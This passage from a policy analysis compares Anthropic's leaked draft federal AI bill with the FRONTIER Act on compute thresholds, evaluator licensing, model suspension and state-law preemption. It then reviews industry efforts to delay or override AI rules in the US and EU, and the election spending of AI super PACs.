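The lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The FRONTIER Act would let Anthropic release those models without the transparency report it requires for frontier models. Under Anthropic's own draft, any of them trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would count as frontier models. Anthropic presumably knew its own figures when it chose the threshold, so the choice is hard to explain as an attempt to escape regulation.

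It might still have been an easy concession, because Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models and a competitor that publishes less would have to change more.

### Who may call themselves an evaluator

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer may pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any official standard. He quotes Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Evidence from Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, suggests Bullock's concern is justified.

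The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for evaluators to be lenient. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its testing methods. It would lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could order another assessment to check the findings. These provisions resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat, although the developer would still choose the evaluator and probably pay it.

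Hashim's comparison is fairest for the largest developers, probably about five companies, because only they would need a licensed evaluator under the bill. Middle-tier developers would have a yearly audit by a third party that needs no licence, much as in Illinois. The bill protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves wilful misconduct. The June draft shielded them from liability too, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Such a shield may attract evaluators to a risky business, but it also removes one reason to be careful.

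The bill also leaves a lot to evaluators' judgement. They would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer forecasts $50 billion in benefits from a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass, even though the developer would have supplied most of the evidence for the $50 billion.

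### Who may stop a model

Both texts reserve suspension for an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in who decides on suspension and when.

The bill's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use by an order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the government must show adequate evidence for the order. Except for constitutional claims, the developer can't challenge the order in court until the Secretary makes it final.

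Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a court before anything stopped. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators.

Suppose an evaluator concludes on a Monday that a model is about to help someone release a pathogen. Both texts give the evaluator 72 hours to tell Commerce. Under the bill, the Secretary could on Thursday order the developer to withdraw the model. Under Anthropic's draft, if Commerce took a week to prepare its case and the court took another week to decide, the model would stay available two weeks longer. A judge might well act faster in an emergency, but would be seeing the technical evidence for the first time.

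The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. At Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026, a 45-day suspension of a model that brought in half its sales would cost the company about $2.9 billion. A 10% chance of an attack that does $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a judge who compared only these two sums would leave the model on sale.

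Calvin's point matters more when the danger is uncertain than when it is clear. Few judges would ignore a looming catastrophe because a statute didn't mention it, but in an uncertain case the developer can bring sales figures while Commerce has only an estimate of the danger.

There is a good argument for going to court before forcing a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models on evidence that, according to the company, officials described only verbally. A court would probably have asked to see that evidence. A judge is also harder to lobby than a cabinet secretary, who may be negotiating with the company about other things.

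But a court can examine a case only if Commerce brings one. If a developer persuades the Secretary that its model is safe enough, or has an ally in the White House, neither text requires anyone to act. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders and notify Congress of emergency ones, but not to explain a decision to do nothing. Anthropic's draft leaves Commerce the same freedom and makes it harder for an official who does want to act. It would therefore do more to protect developers from a hostile government than to protect the public from a government that does what developers want.

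The FRONTIER Act would also limit the executive. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft likewise bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on those grounds. Calvin concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

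A developer that ignored an order under the FRONTIER Act could owe $10 million a day, which is less than 8% of what Anthropic earned each day that spring. Prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully broke the order would probably be a stronger deterrent.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the draft put the company's public framework into legal language, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what this might look like. He added that it left out some things the company wanted, partly because some ideas were too new to put into law. His statement appears with objections in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

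Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that the draft already preserved state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability.

Cimino was less definite about the other criticisms. He agreed that the standard for blocking a model shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power, but he wanted protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to how American law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary risks, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to withdraw the model first and argue afterwards. He added that even the workplace law allows a temporary court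 order without notice to the employer.

Cimino said the draft had taken its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the draft might not have prevented the June order that Anthropic objected to.

No revised draft seems to have been public by early December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei acknowledged mistakes on 7 December, saying that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task. This fits awkwardly with the spokesperson's October statement, which presented the bill as the company's own proposals and urged Congress to act on them. Both could be true if the staff believed they were following the framework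 and Amodei, once the criticism began, thought they had not.

Anthropic may have had more influence on the Senate than its draft alone suggests. In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company can hold up a bill for being too weak as well as for being too strong. But if the report is accurate, one developer's objections delayed an agreement among three prominent senators from two parties.

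### Public promises and private drafts

Anthropic's June framework called for governments to be able to block dangerous deployments, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft contains that power, so it isn't a reversal. But it also includes a court that owes no deference to the regulator or the evaluators, which a reader of the framework's main demand might not have expected.

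The two differ more on preemption. Cimino says Anthropic has held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it sets a very strong federal standard. The draft would displace California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws without giving Commerce the power to set standards for evaluators. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time".

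Anthropic's draft differs most clearly from a public statement the company made in 2025. When it endorsed California's SB 53 that year, Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology developed. The draft, written a year later, left most such updates to Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 also called for preempting state law. Nobody has published a private federal bill by OpenAI, so it's unknown whether its private requests were any closer to its public ones. The nearest comparison is Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in testimony before disowning the bill's liability shield. In both cases, a company's detailed text gave developers more protection than its public statements suggested.

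### Interest, principle or compromise

Anthropic's draft sets a training threshold of 10²⁵, ten times stricter than the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶, and anyone with the training records can check whether a model meets it. The draft is looser on who may evaluate a model and on how much proof the government needs to stop one, and both of these provisions leave more room for judgement. A developer could expect legislators to notice the stricter threshold, but few of them to study the standard of review in a federal court.

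The pattern has exceptions. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research, which depend little on simple counting. A single unfinished draft from one company also can't show that developers generally concede on numbers to keep their freedom elsewhere.

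Self-interest would explain much of Anthropic's draft. In 2026 the government had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk and forced two of its models off the market, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That worry would explain why Anthropic insists on a court, but not why it proposes a compute threshold that covers more Claude models.

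Anthropic might also believe that regulators don't yet know enough to set good standards. In 2024, almost two years before the government took its models off the market, it argued that California should rely on deterrence rather than on enforcement before harm occurs. The June dispute alone is therefore less likely to have produced the draft's distrust of officials. However, Anthropic already had a commercial reason to prefer light supervision in 2024, and its 2025 statement about updating rules is evidence against the view that it doubts regulators' knowledge.

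Cimino's explanation is closer to compromise. He says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation. Others object to preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Two months before Anthropic last edited its draft, three Republicans and three Democrats had sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which included licensed evaluators and a power to suspend models. Anthropic therefore didn't need to give up those safeguards to find sponsors in both parties, though it may have thought that bill could never pass the Senate.

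Earlier versions of the draft would help distinguish between these explanations. If the requirement to go to court was added only after 12 June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company was probably protecting itself. If it was there in the spring, that explanation is weaker. Letters from the congressional offices could show whether the offices asked for unlicensed evaluators or Anthropic proposed them. A record of what Anthropic told the three senators would show whether the company was trying to strengthen or weaken their bill.

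The promised revision could also be informative. Restoring some powers to the states would answer the loudest criticism while requiring Anthropic to give up little. Accepting licensed evaluators, or an order that took effect before a court had ruled, would be more informative because either could block one of the company's releases. Even then, Anthropic would have made the concession after a leak, so it would be hard to know what it would have settled for in private.

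## Can firms avoid a strong trigger by moving or delaying the decision?

The preemption clauses in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would displace even well-written state laws. A firm that fails to weaken a trigger in one legislature can ask a higher one to override it. The firm can also ask for a later start date, challenge the law in court, or help elect people who will repeal it. AI companies and their allies have tried most of these tactics since 2025, with mixed results.

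### A ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Bullock notes that this moratorium offered "essentially nothing" in place of those laws. Its supporters chose a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with money. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance a condition of broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Law professor Gabriel Weil called the new money "a fig leaf".

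That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and its lobbying annoyed the White House, according to Transformer. The opponents also included 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans.

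On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the moratorium still failed despite support from some of the world's richest companies.

Supporters of preemption tried again in November, through the annual defence bill. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded largely by the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national standard. Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the bill in early December.

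### The case for one national rule

The Attorney General's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026) gives the usual argument for preemption. It quotes President Trump's complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is especially hard for start-ups to follow. Suppose 20 states each pass a law that costs a developer $200,000 a year. The total of $4 million would be 10% of the small developer's annual budget in the licensing example and 0.04% of the large developer's.

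This argument is stronger for some laws than others. A state law on hiring software can affect thousands of small firms, whereas California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest frontier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The three states' laws are also very similar, so large developers don't face much of a patchwork.

Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, based on what a government can administer. Illinois requires audits but gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the state has little capacity to supervise a technical programme for companies in other states. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for audits and safety reports. Bullock would accept a federal law that displaced state rules only on the subjects it covered, such as audits and incident reporting. Neither his argument nor the patchwork argument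 justifies removing state laws without replacing them.

### An executive order and a lawsuit

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, a few days after preemption failed in Congress. It told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to list the most onerous state laws, and states with such laws risked losing some broadband money. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* calls the order a key industry priority and cites a survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

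The order could not cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Commerce must first refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must block the law. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later in December despite the threat. Alex Bores, the act's co-author, told Irwin in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* that he might be the only state legislator to have had an AI safety bill signed after the order.

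xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, brought the first big case on 9 April 2026, when it sued Colorado over SB 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later with its own complaint, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm. Proskauer, another law firm, thought this was the first time the government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The law was an obvious target because it was the only state law the order had criticised by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

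xAI got some relief before any ruling. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against the company until the court had decided whether to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Other firms had no such promise, and Proskauer was still advising employers to prepare for the law to start on 30 June. A lawsuit can therefore buy a well-funded company a delay that its smaller competitors don't get.

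Colorado then replaced the law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The suit may have hurried legislators, but they might well have rewritten the law without it, because they had already postponed it once and the governor had wanted changes since he signed it in 2024.

### Europe moves its dates

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause of the AI Act, covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, but on 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

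SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before many of the original duties would have started. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS list the new dates.

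| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

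The companies got a 16-month delay for the listed uses and a one-year delay for products, but no pause for general-purpose models. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that the AI Office's enforcement role began on schedule, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus expanded that role. The campaign therefore postponed the rules for particular uses but left the compute threshold in place. Incident reporting for high-risk systems is presumably delayed too, since nothing legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

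The Commission's reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Businesses had the same worry, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The reason is a decent one, because without a standard a small firm has to pay lawyers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means. Sweden's prime minister and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also called for a pause. Industry very probably contributed to the delay, but the late standards were already a problem for the Commission.

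The public may lose more than 16 months of protection, because the Act's transition rule generally covers a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling applicant-ranking software in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities, however, eventually have to comply.

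### Who sets the pace of standards

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the European standards, mostly through a joint committee on AI. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee in January 2025 and found that about 55% worked for companies or consultancies. Such committees rely on people whose employers can spare them for months of meetings, so a charity with one AI specialist can hardly keep up. However, national standards bodies cast the formal votes, and a majority of seats isn't evidence that companies slowed the work. Many of them wanted the standards soon because the presumption of compliance is valuable. The subject was also new, and the committee had to start before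 legislators finished the Act.

The Commission was late too. It missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

Still, a law that waits for standards gives the people who write them some control over when it starts. Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains that the Commission's November proposal linked the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a final date if none appeared. The adopted version fixes the dates instead. This gave companies the longest delay the proposal would have allowed, but it also means that another missed deadline in the standards committee won't postpone the duties by itself. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. Companies would have less to gain from a slow committee if the Commission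 used that power early.

### What campaign money bought

Companies can also try to change who makes the decision. In the United States they do this mainly through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's total at $40 million. Both networks therefore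 depend on people or companies with a large stake in AI law.

Their biggest fight was over Bores's candidacy in June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

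Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but his loss is weak evidence that sponsoring an AI safety law hurts a candidate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* adds that a group backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, who also had the retiring congressman's support.

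Leading the Future told Newsday that it supported regulation led by Congress, and that Anthropic and its investors were trying to buy Bores a seat. Anthropic's allies did spend money, but only after Bores had written his bill, so the spending is poor evidence that they had bought his views.

The groups' high win rates in the summer are weak evidence of their influence if they mostly backed favourites. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 25 primary wins among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was favoured but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

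Leading the Future did worse in the November general election. It backed Republicans in close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost. Gage says the network lost every competitive race it entered, but Sataua's list of close races includes a Florida Democrat it had supported, who won by five points. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Since Public First paid for both, the national swing to the Democrats probably mattered much more than the advertising.

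Estimates of total spending by AI groups range from about $72 million to $79 million. Gage attributes $27.9 million to the industry's side and $44.4 million to groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry's political power. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money's main purpose may be to frighten legislators who never become targets, so it could have an effect even when the groups lose elections. If 50 legislators dropped a bill after watching what happened to Bores, Leading the Future's election record wouldn't show it. White thinks the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes largely from this kind of fear, and that their losses have weakened it. The AI groups can also support whoever seems likely to win. Leading the Future funded a group backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, while Public First ran advertisements praising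 his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### Did blocking federal law backfire?

Transformer argued in May 2026 that the industry's opponents of regulation had hurt themselves by keeping Congress from acting. Meanwhile, states passed stronger laws, and with each one the industry would have to concede more to get a federal deal. The Illinois House had just unanimously passed SB 315, which included an audit requirement that California's and New York's laws lacked. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported all three states' laws, said safety advocates would no longer accept "a weak deal on federal preemption". Leading the Future's non-profit arm praised the Illinois bill only after it had passed.

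The order of events fits the argument, and the federal bills of 2026 offer much more than the empty moratorium of 2025. But the Illinois vote can't have been the main reason Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included outside assessors in their draft, because they published it about a week after that vote, following months of negotiation. Bullock credits the alarming hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model for much of the change in Washington, and those abilities may have influenced legislators in Illinois too.

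State laws didn't get steadily stricter either. California passed SB 1047 in 2024, before anyone in Congress had proposed the moratorium, and the law it enacted a year later was weaker. New York narrowed the RAISE Act in the same month that Trump signed his order. Blocking federal law gave states time to act, but companies still weakened the laws that states produced.

The midterms may have made the delay worse for the industry, because the companies that opposed a modest federal law in 2025 could now get a stricter one. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. President Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

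### The triggers most at risk

| Route | Most exposed | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption | State incident reporting, audits and compute thresholds | Negligence and other general law |
| Delay | Evaluations and audits that need new standards | Existing liability law |
| Lawsuits against the statute | State duties with novel requirements | Long-established common law |
| Non-enforcement | Licensing, reporting and anything only an official can enforce | Private claims for damages |
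| Elections | Triggers that need a new statute or regular updates | Rules that courts already apply |

Congress could remove a state reporting duty with one sentence, because the duty exists only in an AI statute. General negligence law is harder to displace by accident. The June 2026 House draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" AI development but spared generally applicable ones. Bullock thinks courts would look at a law's effect rather than its stated subject. If so, a state could lose a rule about selling chatbots to children if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

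Federal law can preempt common-law claims. A federal statute on medical devices bars states from adding their own "requirements", and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this also blocked injured patients' negligence claims. A legislature that wants to keep liability should therefore say so explicitly.

Delay especially weakens a fixed compute threshold, because training keeps getting more efficient in the meantime. By the time the duty begins, the threshold would cover fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

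A long delay before a requirement takes effect also gives opponents time to seek federal preemption. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028, so Congress could override it before anyone has carried out an audit.
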